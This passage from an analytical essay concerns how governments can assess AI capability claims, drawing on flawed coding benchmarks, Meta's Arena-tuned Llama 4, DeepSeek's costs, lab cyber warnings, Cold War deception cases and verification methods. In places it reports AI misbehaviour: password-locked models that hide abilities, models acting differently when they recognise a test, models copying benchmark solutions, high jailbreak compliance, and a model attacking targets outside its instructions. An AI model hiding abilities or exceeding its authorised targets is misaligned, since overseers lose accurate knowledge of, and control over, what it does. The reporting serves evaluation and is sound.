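A benchmark can also contain errors. SWE-bench Verified, long one of the most widely used programming tests, contains 500 real problems from open-source software. The model writes a fix without seeing the tests that will check it. OpenAI, which created this version of the benchmark, audited 138 problems that one of its older models often failed. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious flaws in 59.4% of them. One set of tests looked for a function named "get_annotation", a name the problem description never mentioned, so a model could fix the fault correctly and still fail.

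The 82 flawed problems make up about 16% of the benchmark. If none of them can be solved fairly, the highest score a model could fairly get is about 84%. The best models had reached 80.9%, which left almost no room to measure further progress. A score of 95% would have been suspicious, because the model had probably seen the answers. OpenAI found that all the leading models it tested could reproduce details of the original fixes or problem descriptions, which they must have learned in training.

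OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best models' scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It then audited that benchmark too, estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation. Some tests lowered models' scores by rejecting correct solutions, while others inflated them by checking so little that an incomplete fix could pass. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, on the forum LessWrong, puts the share of unsolvable cases at 15% to 24%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the company Artificial Analysis had already removed the benchmark from its rankings after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

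OpenAI has an interest in which tests the industry uses, because its own models compete on them. But it published examples that others can check, and admitting that it had recommended a bad benchmark was embarrassing. The improvement on SWE-Bench Pro was probably partly real. However, a foreign analyst who extrapolated from it to predict the next year's American models would have mistaken some copied answers for progress.

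### The version that took the test

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model, and advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena. This website, also known as Chatbot Arena, shows users two anonymous answers and ranks models by which answers people prefer. The score put Maverick second, behind a Google model. But Meta's announcement attributed the score to an "experimental chat version", which was not the model it had released. Simon Willison, who writes frequently about AI models, missed that phrase when he reported the ranking in *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, and then added a correction.

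LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison 2025). This version gave longer answers with more formatting and many emoticons (The Decoder, *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*, 2025). When LMArena tested the released version, it ranked 32nd, according to a post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks (The Decoder, *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*). LeCun had fallen out with Meta's management and was leaving to start his own company, but his account on this point matched what others had found.

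A developer can also test many versions of a model and publish only the best result. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 versions on LMArena in the month before the Llama 4 release. If all 27 were equally good and chance moved each rating up or down by about 10 points (one standard deviation), the highest rating would on average be about 20 points too high. The researchers recommended that LMArena publish every score. Several of them worked for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this.

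Because Meta had published Maverick's weights, anyone could run the released version and find the difference. With a closed model, a rival can't easily tell whether the version on sale is the one that earned the score.

### When a score is too low

An analyst who corrected every score downwards would underestimate some systems. OpenAI tested Astra on cyberattack benchmarks without its usual safeguards. The version it sells will check code for flaws and help repair them, but refuses more advanced tasks such as writing a *proof-of-concept exploit*, a sample attack that shows a flaw can be exploited. OpenAI kept the strongest cyber functions for a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A foreign intelligence service that tried these tasks with a paid subscription would therefore see much less than OpenAI itself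 could do.

The service might find a way around the safeguards, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra resists such attempts much better than Sol did. The service could instead wait a few months for an open-weight model to catch up, then try to train the refusals away.

The best model may also still be unreleased. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 Erdős problems by 29 October 2026, two months after Astra's benchmark run. Many of the solutions were among more than 700 proofs that OpenAI published at once. The proofs came from an unreleased model, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). OpenAI may have spent far more than $300 on each proof, so the comparison doesn't show how much better the new model is. But a ministry that had taken 3% as OpenAI's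 limit would have had to revise its estimate very soon.

A model that recognises a test may also behave differently than it would in ordinary use, so its score can be too high or too low.

### DeepSeek's training cost

Developers also display how cheaply they can build a model. In December 2024 DeepSeek published a technical report on V3, the base model for R1, which it released the following month. DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million hours of Nvidia H800 chip time at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Many people took this as the cost of creating R1, or even of building a leading AI company.

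DeepSeek had written that its published training cost for V3 covered only the final training run and left out earlier research and experiments. The figure also left out salaries and the price of the 2,048 chips used to train the model. At a rough guess of $30,000 each, the chips would have cost about $61 million to buy, eleven times the published figure.

The narrow claim is plausible, and outsiders can check it roughly. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter used for each token, or piece of a word, in the training data. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek says it trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. To finish in the stated time, each chip would have to do about 3.3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. That is about a third of an H800's maximum speed in the common 16-bit number format, which is realistic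 for a well-run training job. But the check relies on DeepSeek's figure for the amount of data, and outsiders can't use it to find out how many failed runs came before.

DeepSeek disclosed more in September 2025, when its researchers wrote in *Nature* that turning V3 into R1 had cost another $294,000, using 512 H800 chips. They also disclosed that the company owned older A100 chips, which were restricted separately, and had used them for preparatory experiments. They acknowledged that the web pages in V3's training data contained many answers from OpenAI's models, but denied having included them deliberately. Some of V3's ability may therefore have come from work that other companies had paid for. SemiAnalysis, an outside research firm, estimated early in 2025 that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion.

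A rival could conclude from all this that a team with DeepSeek's skill, data and chips could repeat the last step for about $6 million, but not that a new company could match DeepSeek for the same amount. Governments trying to restrict China's access to chips had reason to care about the distinction, since the larger the hidden costs, the more the chips still mattered.

### Warnings about dangerous models

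Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but kept it from general release because it considered the model too powerful. On 7 August, OpenAI warned that it could not rule out "critical cyber capabilities" in Astra. OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, that the model had these capabilities, and began selling it two days later. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) places a model at the Critical level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and turn them into working attacks without human help.

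Laboratory announcements, like the companies' warnings at the Security Council, signal to rival states that a company has built something powerful. They also advertise the company to customers who want the strongest model for finding flaws in their own software.

Readers have good reason to suspect marketing. OpenAI wrote the definition of Critical, ran the tests and chose when to announce the result. Before the launch, its officials also briefed reporters on Astra's ability to find flaws, according to Reuters' *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails* (2026). Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) said the restricted launch echoed Anthropic's launch of Mythos and described OpenAI as trying to regain the initiative. In *Mythos or mirage*, Jowers (2026) advised security specialists to look past the marketing of Mythos to the problems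 of running it. He was writing for Airbus Protect, which sells cybersecurity services and so has a commercial interest of its own.

The phrase "cannot rule out" is also easy to say. It is true of any model that nobody has tested thoroughly.

On the other hand, the warnings also had drawbacks for the companies. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new security rules. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, also announced a two-week pause in some of the training that prepares its models for release, although its agents' break-in at Hugging Face was another reason for that pause. Anthropic lost sales by withholding Mythos. Semafor reports that the model's capabilities attracted regulators' attention, and that the Pentagon confirmed its ban on Mythos on the day Astra was launched. OpenAI also doesn't give every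 model its most alarming label, Critical. It had rated Sol and its earlier models no higher than High, the level below.

Disagreement about Mythos made governments want independent evidence, according to *That Mythos moment*, by the law firm Stephenson Harwood. Anthropic gave early access to the UK government's AI Security Institute, which had tested models' cyber skills since 2023 and so could compare Mythos with earlier ones. The Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The Institute also tested it on a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where a complete attack requires 32 steps and would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had finished it. Mythos completed 22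 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

This confirmed that Mythos was a real improvement, but not that it could break into a well-defended network. The simulated company had no staff trying to stop the attack, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. Mythos also failed to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which represents an industrial site. But the Institute limited each run to 100 million tokens and found that Mythos was still improving as it approached the limit, so an attacker willing to pay for more tokens might do better.

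Three weeks later the Institute published its test of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The model passed 71.4% of the expert tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos, and finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. These differences are too small to rank the models. Mythos's score is 4 points lower here than in the Institute's first report, and ten attempts are too few to distinguish a model that succeeds three times from one that succeeds twice. Willison (2026) pointed out that GPT-5.5 was already on general sale. Anthropic may have been too cautious or OpenAI too careless, but Mythos was soon no longer the only model this dangerous.

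Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that by mid-May a newer version of Mythos had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. A ministry that relied on the April test would have underestimated the model only a month later.

The Institute tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's filters for cyber requests switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that Astra completed a simulated *supply-chain attack* against targets outside its instructions in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. Such an attack reaches its victims through software they trust. In OpenAI's own test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target, Astra had done so in 0% of cases and Sol in 48%. The two tests rank the models in opposite order,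 but both results may be correct because the tests differ. The Institute's result supports the warning about Astra's skill but weakens OpenAI's claim about its obedience.

A company can profit from telling the truth, so an analyst should judge these warnings by their likelihood ratio, not by the company's motive. To use invented numbers, suppose a company with a dangerous model would say that it "cannot rule out" the danger 80% of the time, and one with an ordinary model would say so 40% of the time. The likelihood ratio is only 2. If the company also delays its work and lets a government institute publish a test that shows a clear improvement, the figures might be 50% and 5%. The ratio would then be 10, and most of the increase would come from the test.

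### A worked reading of the Astra announcement

A foreign ministry assessing OpenAI's announcement of Astra on launch day can start with the small print. The scores are the highest Astra reached at any effort setting, and OpenAI ran the tests in its own research environment or through its interface for programmers. The company notes that ordinary ChatGPT may give slightly different output. The video clips of Astra using a computer are edited excerpts.

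OpenAI calls Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". But in its own results table, Astra scores 61.2 on Artificial Analysis's index of general ability, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 65.7. Astra also scores lower on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, with 57.2% against Fable's 65.0%. The ministry can safely report that Astra is among the best models, and that whether it is the best depends on the test.

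On ExploitBench, which asks a model to turn known software flaws into working attacks, Astra scored 100% and Sol 78.5%. OpenAI worried that the models might have learned about these flaws in training, so it built a second test from flaws from the previous three months. Astra scored 39.0% on that test and Sol 5.5%. The recent flaws may also have been harder to exploit. Either way, the 100% score probably overstates how well Astra handles unfamiliar flaws. The first test also makes Astra's improvement over Sol look much too small, since Astra scored about seven times as high as Sol on the recent flaws.

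The ministry could conclude that:

- OpenAI has a model that is far better than its predecessor at exploiting recently discovered flaws. A test that the security company Irregular carried out with OpenAI supports this. On real, current software and hardware, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol 34, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.
- The public version does less than the model OpenAI tested. The company plans to loosen the limits for users in its Daybreak programme, so some outsiders will soon be able to do more.
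- Computing costs won't stop many attackers. At OpenAI's prices of $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, a run of 100 million tokens would cost between $1,000 and $5,000 at the standard rates.

It could not conclude that:

- Astra could break into the ministry's own network. ExploitBench has no defenders, and in Irregular's test Astra solved none of the challenges at the highest level, "Elite".
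- American military or intelligence agencies use the unrestricted version. The announcement doesn't mention any that do.
- Astra is OpenAI's best model, or that its lead will last long enough to matter in a dispute.
- OpenAI could run thousands of attacks at once, because that depends on how many chips it can spare.
- Astra will stay within its instructions. The ministry has only OpenAI's own tests on launch day, and the British result doesn't appear for another 25 days.

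The ministry doesn't need to settle any of these questions before it updates its software. The update would be worthwhile even if Astra were only half as good as OpenAI claims, because other developers will probably have similar models within months.

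## Misleading a rival about what a system can do

Deliberate deception is harder for a ministry to correct for than marketing, which it can check by reading the small print, because the deceiver may have worked out in advance what the ministry will check. Enough Cold War records are now public to show how some deceptions worked and why others failed.

### Four aims

A government may want to seem stronger than it is, so that a rival gives way or decides not to attack. Or it may want to seem weaker, so that the rival relaxes. Mahnken writes that the PLA long concealed its new weapons under a strategy of "hide and bide", to avoid provoking a concerted response.

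A third aim is to draw the rival into research that is unlikely to work. From 1959 the FBI used an American army sergeant, Joseph Cassidy, as a double agent. Over two decades he gave Soviet intelligence more than 4,000 documents about a nerve gas that American officials thought nobody could turn into a weapon. They hoped the Soviet Union would waste money on it. The risk is that the rival's scientists may succeed where the sender's failed.

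A government can also show what a weapon does while lying about how it works. The rival can then confirm the weapon's effect and still be deceived about the mechanism, which matters for building a defence.

A state may want to make a weapon look stronger and also hide how it works. These aims can conflict, because making it look stronger gives the rival a reason to study it closely.

### The Homing Overlay Experiment

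The best-documented rigged test, the US Army's Homing Overlay Experiment, belongs to the first kind, though its planners also hoped to influence Soviet spending. The Army tried to destroy a mock nuclear warhead in space by hitting it with an interceptor. Earlier interceptors carried nuclear explosives because they couldn't reliably hit a warhead.

The Eagle's *The Homing Overlay Experiment* (2007), an article by the Army command's historians, describes the procedure. A target took off from Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, and about 20 minutes later an interceptor took off from Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific, 4,500 miles away. Above the atmosphere, the interceptor's infrared sensor searched for the target's heat and its computer steered it towards the target. Just before impact, the interceptor opened a 13-foot net of metal spokes to improve its chances of a hit.

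The Army flew four missile interceptor tests in 1983 and 1984. The General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress, reported in *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1994) that the Defense Department had a secret plan to make a near miss look like a hit in the first two. The target carried explosives and a sensor so that it would blow up even if the interceptor only passed nearby. The planners wanted to influence arms control talks, Soviet spending on countermeasures, and Soviet beliefs about American missile defence, according to European Stars and Stripes' *Star wars tests allegedly rigged to deceive soviets* (1994).

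The plan failed because it needed a near miss, and the Army's interceptors missed by too much. An observer who could track both objects would not have believed that an interceptor had destroyed a target from far away.

European Stars and Stripes says that three misses were too wide to fool anyone, while GAO says that the department dropped the plan before the third test. Mahnken, citing GAO's full report, gives several reasons for dropping it. After two misses, officials could hardly present the system as reliable. If the Soviets found out about the deception, they might start to doubt American technology in general. The deception was also hard to manage and used staff the programme's managers wanted for other work.

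The plan to deceive was older than the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Ronald Reagan's proposed shield against nuclear missiles. The first test took place in February 1983, a month before Reagan announced SDI. The press later called the affair a "Star Wars" deception, after SDI's nickname.

### The allegations of 1993

On 10 June 1984 the fourth interceptor hit its target, and Washington presented the collision as the first proof that Reagan's missile shield was feasible. Nine years later the New York Times, citing four unnamed former Reagan administration officials, reported that the test was faked. *Reagan's great lie in the sky* (Usborne, 1993) quotes one of them, a Pentagon scientist, as saying "we rigged the test" with a radio beacon that led the interceptor to the target. The scientist said that after three failures the managers feared losing hundreds of millions of dollars from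 Congress.

According to the Los Angeles Times article *Congress, Soviets Fooled on 'Star Wars,' Paper Says*, the officials also said that the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, had approved the wider deception and that it had helped persuade the Soviet Union to spend tens of billions of dollars. Weinberger called the idea of a deception programme "quite absurd". The civilian test director, William Inglis, admitted that the missiles carried beacons but said the beacons were only for tracking the missiles safely from the ground.

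GAO spent the following months checking the records. The table compares the main allegations with GAO's findings. The detail about the receiver comes from a GAO statement quoted in The Eagle.

| Allegation | What GAO found |
|---|---|
| The Defense Department planned to deceive the Soviet Union | It did, for the first two tests |
| A beacon guided the fourth interceptor | The target carried a beacon, but the interceptor had no receiver for it and steered by its infrared sensor |
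| The fourth hit was a fake | The interceptor and target collided, and the collision destroyed the target, not an explosive charge |
| The Pentagon misled Congress about the fourth test | It described the interceptor's performance accurately, but never told Congress about the deception plan or about changes that made the target easier to detect |

Weinberger was therefore wrong to dismiss the idea of a deception programme, and the anonymous officials were wrong about the beacon.

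The changes to the target are harder to judge. The Army had made it more visible in infrared because nobody was sure how well the sensor would perform, and GAO considered this reasonable. It would be fair in an experiment meant only to test whether an interceptor could steer into something it had already detected. But Spencer, Walter and colleagues, who wrote the GAO report, say the target was supposed to represent Soviet warheads. Hitting an easier target is weaker evidence that the interceptor could hit one of those, and Congress couldn't allow for this because it didn't know about the changes.

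Senator David Pryor, who had asked for the investigation, remained convinced that the changes were part of a pattern of deception. The Army's historians, by contrast, report in their article that GAO cleared the fourth test but leave out the plan to fake the earlier ones.

Nobody has established that the deception cost the Soviet Union tens of billions of dollars. None of the five questions GAO set out to answer concerned Soviet spending. The two tests that the Pentagon planned to fake were obvious misses, and the test that impressed people was real. Soviet leaders worried about SDI, but Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* concludes from official Soviet documents that it was not a decisive factor in advancing arms control negotiations. If SDI frightened Moscow, Reagan's speech and America's real lead in computers probably contributed much more to that fear than explosives on a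 target.

### Stealth aircraft

The American deception about stealth aircraft had a better foundation, because the aircraft worked. From 1977 a demonstrator called HAVE BLUE flew against a range of radars, including real Soviet equipment, which could hardly detect it. Mahnken gives the dates on which information came out:

| Date | What the public learned | What the Pentagon still hid |
|---|---|---|
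| June 1975 | Aviation Week reported that companies were studying an aircraft that could escape radar | The details of the designs |
| August 1980 | Defense Secretary Harold Brown announced a technology that "alters the military balance significantly" | The F-117 stealth attack aircraft was about two years from deployment |
| October 1983 | Nothing official | The F-117 was operational |
| November 1988 | The Pentagon unveiled the F-117 and, twelve days later, displayed the B-2 bomber | Precise information about how they avoided detection |

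For five years the United States seemed weaker than it was, because Moscow knew about the research but had no official confirmation that a squadron existed. Domestic politics influenced the timing of disclosure at least as much as strategy. Brown spoke partly to answer criticism of Jimmy Carter's administration for cancelling the B-1 bomber. Reagan's officials accused Carter's of playing politics just before the 1980 election, and waited until just after the 1988 election to unveil the F-117.

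The United States reportedly fed the Soviets false technical information. French intelligence had obtained the "Farewell Dossier", which revealed most of the KGB's efforts to collect Western technology. Green and Long write that American officials allegedly used it to tailor their lies to what Soviet collectors wanted. In 1986 a US Air Force officer helped catch a Soviet air attaché who was looking for stealth secrets. One of the chief architects of the CIA's campaign says, citing unclassified sources, that the Pentagon introduced misleading information about stealth aircraft, space defence and tactical aircraft. He was describing the success of his own work, and his account doesn't establish what the Soviets believed.

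Some of the false information may have arisen without government involvement. In 1986 the Testor's toy company sold a model of an "F-19 Stealth Fighter" that looked little like the F-117.

In 1988 the CIA judged that knowledge of American stealth had helped the Soviets anticipate the threat and possibly focus their research on countering it, but added that it had "no evidence" of a Soviet system that could counter stealth. This is consistent with successful deception, but the Soviets could also have struggled without being deceived. An American intelligence estimate of 1985 had predicted that Soviet air defences would remain vulnerable for at least ten years because their sensors were limited and new equipment took so long to develop. Soviet engineers would have faced the same delays even with perfectly accurate information.

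Mahnken, citing the historian Peter Westwick, reports that the Soviet air defence budget grew by 8% a year after the F-117 entered service, as Moscow bought new radars, missiles and interceptors. The spending may have strained a weak economy. But the Soviets also had to prepare for B-1 bombers and cruise missiles, so we can't tell from the figure how much of the increase was due to stealth, let alone to lies about it. Some of the new equipment would also have been dangerous to American aircraft without stealth.

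### The bomber and missile gaps

In the 1950s the Soviet Union tried to seem stronger than it was. At the Aviation Day show near Moscow in July 1955, its air force set out to make its small fleet of M-4 "Bison" heavy bombers look much larger. In the usual account, ten bombers flew over the crowd, turned round out of sight and came back with eight others, so foreign visitors counted 28.

American analysts soon projected that the Soviet Union would have as many as 800 heavy bombers by 1960, but it never had more than about 200. Besides being misled by the flypast, analysts overestimated how many bombers Soviet factories would build. From July 1956, American U-2 spy planes photographed Soviet airfields, and the photographs showed far fewer Bison bombers than the US Air Force had expected.

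In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a version of its new intercontinental missile. The launch was strong evidence that the country had a powerful rocket, but it did not show how many such rockets it had. In 1959 Nikita Khrushchev claimed that a single factory had produced 250 missiles in a year.

In the late 1950s, American intelligence thought the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years. Satellite photographs brought the estimate down to 10 to 25 launchers by September 1961. The true number was lower still, probably about half a dozen. The first Soviet missile was enormous, slow to prepare for launch and very expensive to base, so Moscow built only a few launch sites while it developed a better missile. John F. Kennedy, who had campaigned on the missile gap, called Khrushchev's bluff by letting him know that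 the Americans knew they were ahead.

### Knowing what the rival expects

The Soviet bluffs matched what many Americans already believed. The US Air Force expected Moscow to want a large bomber fleet because it wanted one itself, and a bigger Soviet fleet was a good argument for a bigger American one. In the stealth deception, the Americans knew from the Farewell Dossier what the Soviets were trying to find out.

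A deceiver also needs to know whether the rival believes the lie. Adolf Tolkachev, an engineer at a Soviet radar design bureau, spied for the United States from 1977 to 1985 and could reveal how far Soviet radar research had progressed. Mahnken considers Tolkachev particularly important but also cites a historian who doubts the case. Without such a source, the deceiver may keep spending money on a deception that the rival doesn't believe.

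A state can more easily make a false claim believable when the claim is about AI. Researchers and officials publish a great deal about what they expect from the next models, and progress has been so fast that a false claim need not sound far-fetched. For example, OpenAI's large gain on ARC-AGI-3 was real, so if a rival state had claimed a jump of that size for a secret model, the size alone would have been a poor reason to doubt it. But finding out what a foreign intelligence agency privately concluded is as hard as ever.

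### Controlling the rival's other sources

Khrushchev could exaggerate the Soviet missile force because foreigners couldn't travel around the country counting missiles. Once satellites could count them, he could no longer do so. The planners of the Homing Overlay Experiment had a similar problem on a smaller scale, because the explosion had to match the interceptor's position.

A lie is more likely to work if it comes through a channel the rival trusts. Between 1986 and 1994, the CIA gave the rest of the American government reports from agents it knew or suspected were controlled by Moscow. The reports mixed true and false information, and some reached Presidents Reagan and George H. W. Bush.

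Whether a state can mislead a rival about what an AI system can do depends mostly on whether outsiders can use the system. A state can stage a film of drones by hiding the operators or showing only its best attempts. A remote demonstration of software is even easier to fake, because the user sees only the answers and can't tell whether they came from the advertised model, a larger one or human experts.

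A false claim about a public model won't last long. Thousands of users can compare the model with its advertised scores, as they did with Meta's Maverick. Engineers who know what happened may also reveal it when they change employers or publish papers. A military model that never leaves a classified network avoids most of these checks, so a government could exaggerate its capabilities for much longer.

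Understating a system's abilities is easier than overstating them, even when the model is public. A developer can release a limited version and say nothing about the better one. It could also train a model to hide an ability. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues experimented with "password-locked" models, which performed badly on certain tasks unless the request contained a password. A small amount of further training on good examples was often enough to bring the ability back. A rival could try this on an open-weight model, but would have much more trouble if it could only send questions to the developer's website.

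### Time before exposure

A deception only has to last until the rival makes the decision the sender wants to influence. The bomber flypast deception lasted about a year, until the U-2 flights, and the missile claims lasted about four years. The secret of how stealth worked lasted longer, and Serbian forces did not shoot down an F-117 until 1999. They displayed parts of it in a museum and reportedly gave others to Russia.

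AI performance claims go out of date within months, which can help a developer that wants to seem stronger than it is. A developer that is half a year behind could claim today the performance it expects to reach in six months. If the work goes well, the claim becomes true before anyone disproves it. But the claim loses its value as soon as other developers reach the same level, so it can't support a long confrontation the way Khrushchev's missile claims did.

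The speed of AI research makes it harder to waste a rival's money with a false training method, because the rival can often test the method on a small model within weeks and abandon it. The exception is a method said to work only on very large models. Testing it might take months of computing on thousands of expensive chips, and a failed test wouldn't prove the claim false.

The deception that suits AI best is showing a real capability while hiding what produced it. A developer could publish real proofs or working programs from a secret model and credit a new algorithm, when most of the improvement had come from using far more chips. A rival could confirm that the results were correct and then spend a year looking for an algorithm that wasn't the main cause. Mahnken suggests hinting at developments in poorly understood areas of science to create uncertainty and impose costs. He wasn't writing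 about this case, but why large models work is poorly understood.

### Faked and inflated displays of AI

The clearest cases of staging come from companies. In 2016 Tesla published a video of a car driving itself, with a caption saying the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. The head of its driver-assistance software later testified that the car had followed a route mapped in advance, and that drivers had taken over during practice runs. In December 2023 Google released a video in which its Gemini model seemed to respond to live footage and speech, but Google had used still images and written prompts, and had shortened the delays before the model's replies.

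Some state displays of technology were false, but they did not amount to a plan to deceive a foreign army about AI. In December 2018 Russian state television praised a dancing robot called Boris at a youth technology forum. Boris was a man in a costume, as Russian websites quickly noticed. The broadcaster may simply have been careless. In 2023 the Iranian military exaggerated its computing abilities, though not in AI, when it presented a circuit board as a product of its work on quantum computing. Outsiders recognised it as a development board that anyone could buy online for a few hundred dollars.

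Chinese drone displays look more like exaggeration than forgery. At Zhuhai in 2016, the supplier showed an animation of a strike alongside a real flight. The accounts of CCTV's 200-drone report omit too many details to support the strongest interpretation of it, but they contain no evidence that anyone faked the test.

These examples offer analysts little reassurance, because they include only deceptions that people discovered. Newspapers did not report the plan to rig the Homing Overlay Experiment until ten years later, after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

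### What deception costs

A government that publicly lies to a rival also misleads its own legislature. The Los Angeles Times reports that false information about SDI reached Congress and helped persuade members to spend more. A military officer said the deception programme "wasn't designed to deceive Congress", but that intention made little difference because Congress and the rival received the same data. Before GAO reported, Pryor warned that "congressional and public confidence" in the Pentagon's test results would be "non-existent" if the allegations proved true.

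Officials can also exaggerate without trying to mislead a foreign rival. GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative* examined seven later SDI flight tests and found that the organisation in charge had inaccurately described some results of four of them. For example, the Army had claimed that one test proved that a shroud protecting the interceptor's sensor worked, but the test hadn't proved this. If a department also keeps a secret deception programme, outsiders can't tell whether such errors are mistakes or lies.

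Allies can suffer from the rival's response even if they never believed the display. A British source told Usborne that London was "privately annoyed but publicly supportive" of SDI. One worry was that a Soviet effort to counter the American shield might put Britain's Trident nuclear missiles at risk. If a state exaggerates its AI-guided weapons, its allies may later face better jammers, and may also plan their defence around help that doesn't exist.

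The rival may arm in response. In 1956, with the bomber gap in the news, Congress added about $900 million to the US Air Force's budget. After Sputnik, the United States also sped up its missile programmes. Khrushchev had frightened a richer country into an arms race, and by the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 it had several times as many intercontinental missiles as the Soviet Union.

A rival that has caught a state faking one display will also trust that state's later displays less. In the earlier example, a successful jamming trial raised the analyst's estimate from 30% to 84%, because a state with a bad swarm had only a 5% chance of passing. If the same state had already faked a display, the analyst might raise that 5% to 30% to allow for rigging. The same trial would then raise the estimate to only 46%. Because of its predecessors' faked film, an honest swarm team would need several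 more successful trials to be believed as much.

A company that exaggerates a model to impress a foreign government also risks being sued, because it makes the same false claim to its customers and investors.

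## Checking a claim, alone or with the rival's cooperation

Khrushchev's missile bluff ended once the United States could count his launchers by satellite. It did not need Moscow's help to do so, and a state can also check some claims about AI on its own. To check others, it needs the rival to give it access to a building, a computer or a model. *Verification* means establishing that a claim is true using evidence the sender does not control. Greater access usually produces better evidence, but it also places a greater burden on the sender.

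The table starts with the methods that need the least access.

| Method | What it establishes | What it misses | Cost to the side being checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running its open-weight models | The least those models can do | Unreleased models and military use | None beyond publishing them |
| Estimating its chips, power and purchases | Roughly how much it could build or run | How well it uses them | Very little |
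| Mathematical proof of a test result | The score of one fixed model | Any other model | A great deal of computing |
| Sealed test on a trusted machine | The score of one fixed model | Any other model | The risk that someone breaks the seal |
| Test by outside evaluators | The score, and often how the model reached it | Any model they don't see | Secrets the evaluators may learn |
| Inspection of data centres | What equipment is at the sites inspectors visit | Sites nobody has declared | Locations, layouts and perhaps data |

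A state that shows off a weapon wants its rival to believe the weapon is real, so it has a reason to cooperate with a check. Arms control inspectors have a harder job because they must confirm that a state does not have something, and a state that is breaking the rules will not want to help them.

### Testing the rival's published models

When a developer publishes a model's weights, a foreign government can test the model on its own computers. The developer doesn't find out what the testers asked and can't replace the model partway through the tests. The testers can also train the model to stop refusing requests and see what it can do without those refusals.

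In its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (September 2025), the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4, on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost all of them. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks. One American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance.

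CAISI then tested how easily users could misuse the models, using a common *jailbreak*, a way of wording requests to get round a model's refusals. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. This is evidence about safeguards rather than ability, but it means DeepSeek's safeguards do little to stop a foreign tester from finding out what its models can do.

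CAISI's later evaluations covered Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, and DeepSeek V4 Pro. In spring 2026, CAISI estimated that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier, because it performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released the previous August. DeepSeek's own scores suggested a smaller gap. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute put the gap on cyber tasks at four to seven months.

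Like Epoch AI's estimates of the open-weight lag, these figures leave out unreleased models on both sides. They also leave out any version the PLA has trained on its own data.

A government that grades its rival's models has a stake in the result. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the DeepSeek evaluation to argue that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". His department restricts chip sales to China, so evidence that Chinese models are behind can make its policy look successful. CAISI also counted how often the models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives, which may matter to a customer but does not measure how well a model writes software.

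It isn't clear which way these interests push the results. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has argued that American laboratories must keep their lead because "dangerous" Chinese models are being used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That argument works only if Chinese models are both behind American ones and capable enough to be a threat.

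A government could most easily get the ranking it wants by putting less effort into the rival's models, for instance by giving them a worse harness. But anyone with enough chips, including DeepSeek, can download the same weights and repeat the test. CAISI also found V4 Pro cheaper to use than a comparable OpenAI model on five of seven benchmarks, a result it would have been less likely to publish if it wanted only to promote American products.

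### Estimating capability from chips, power and purchases

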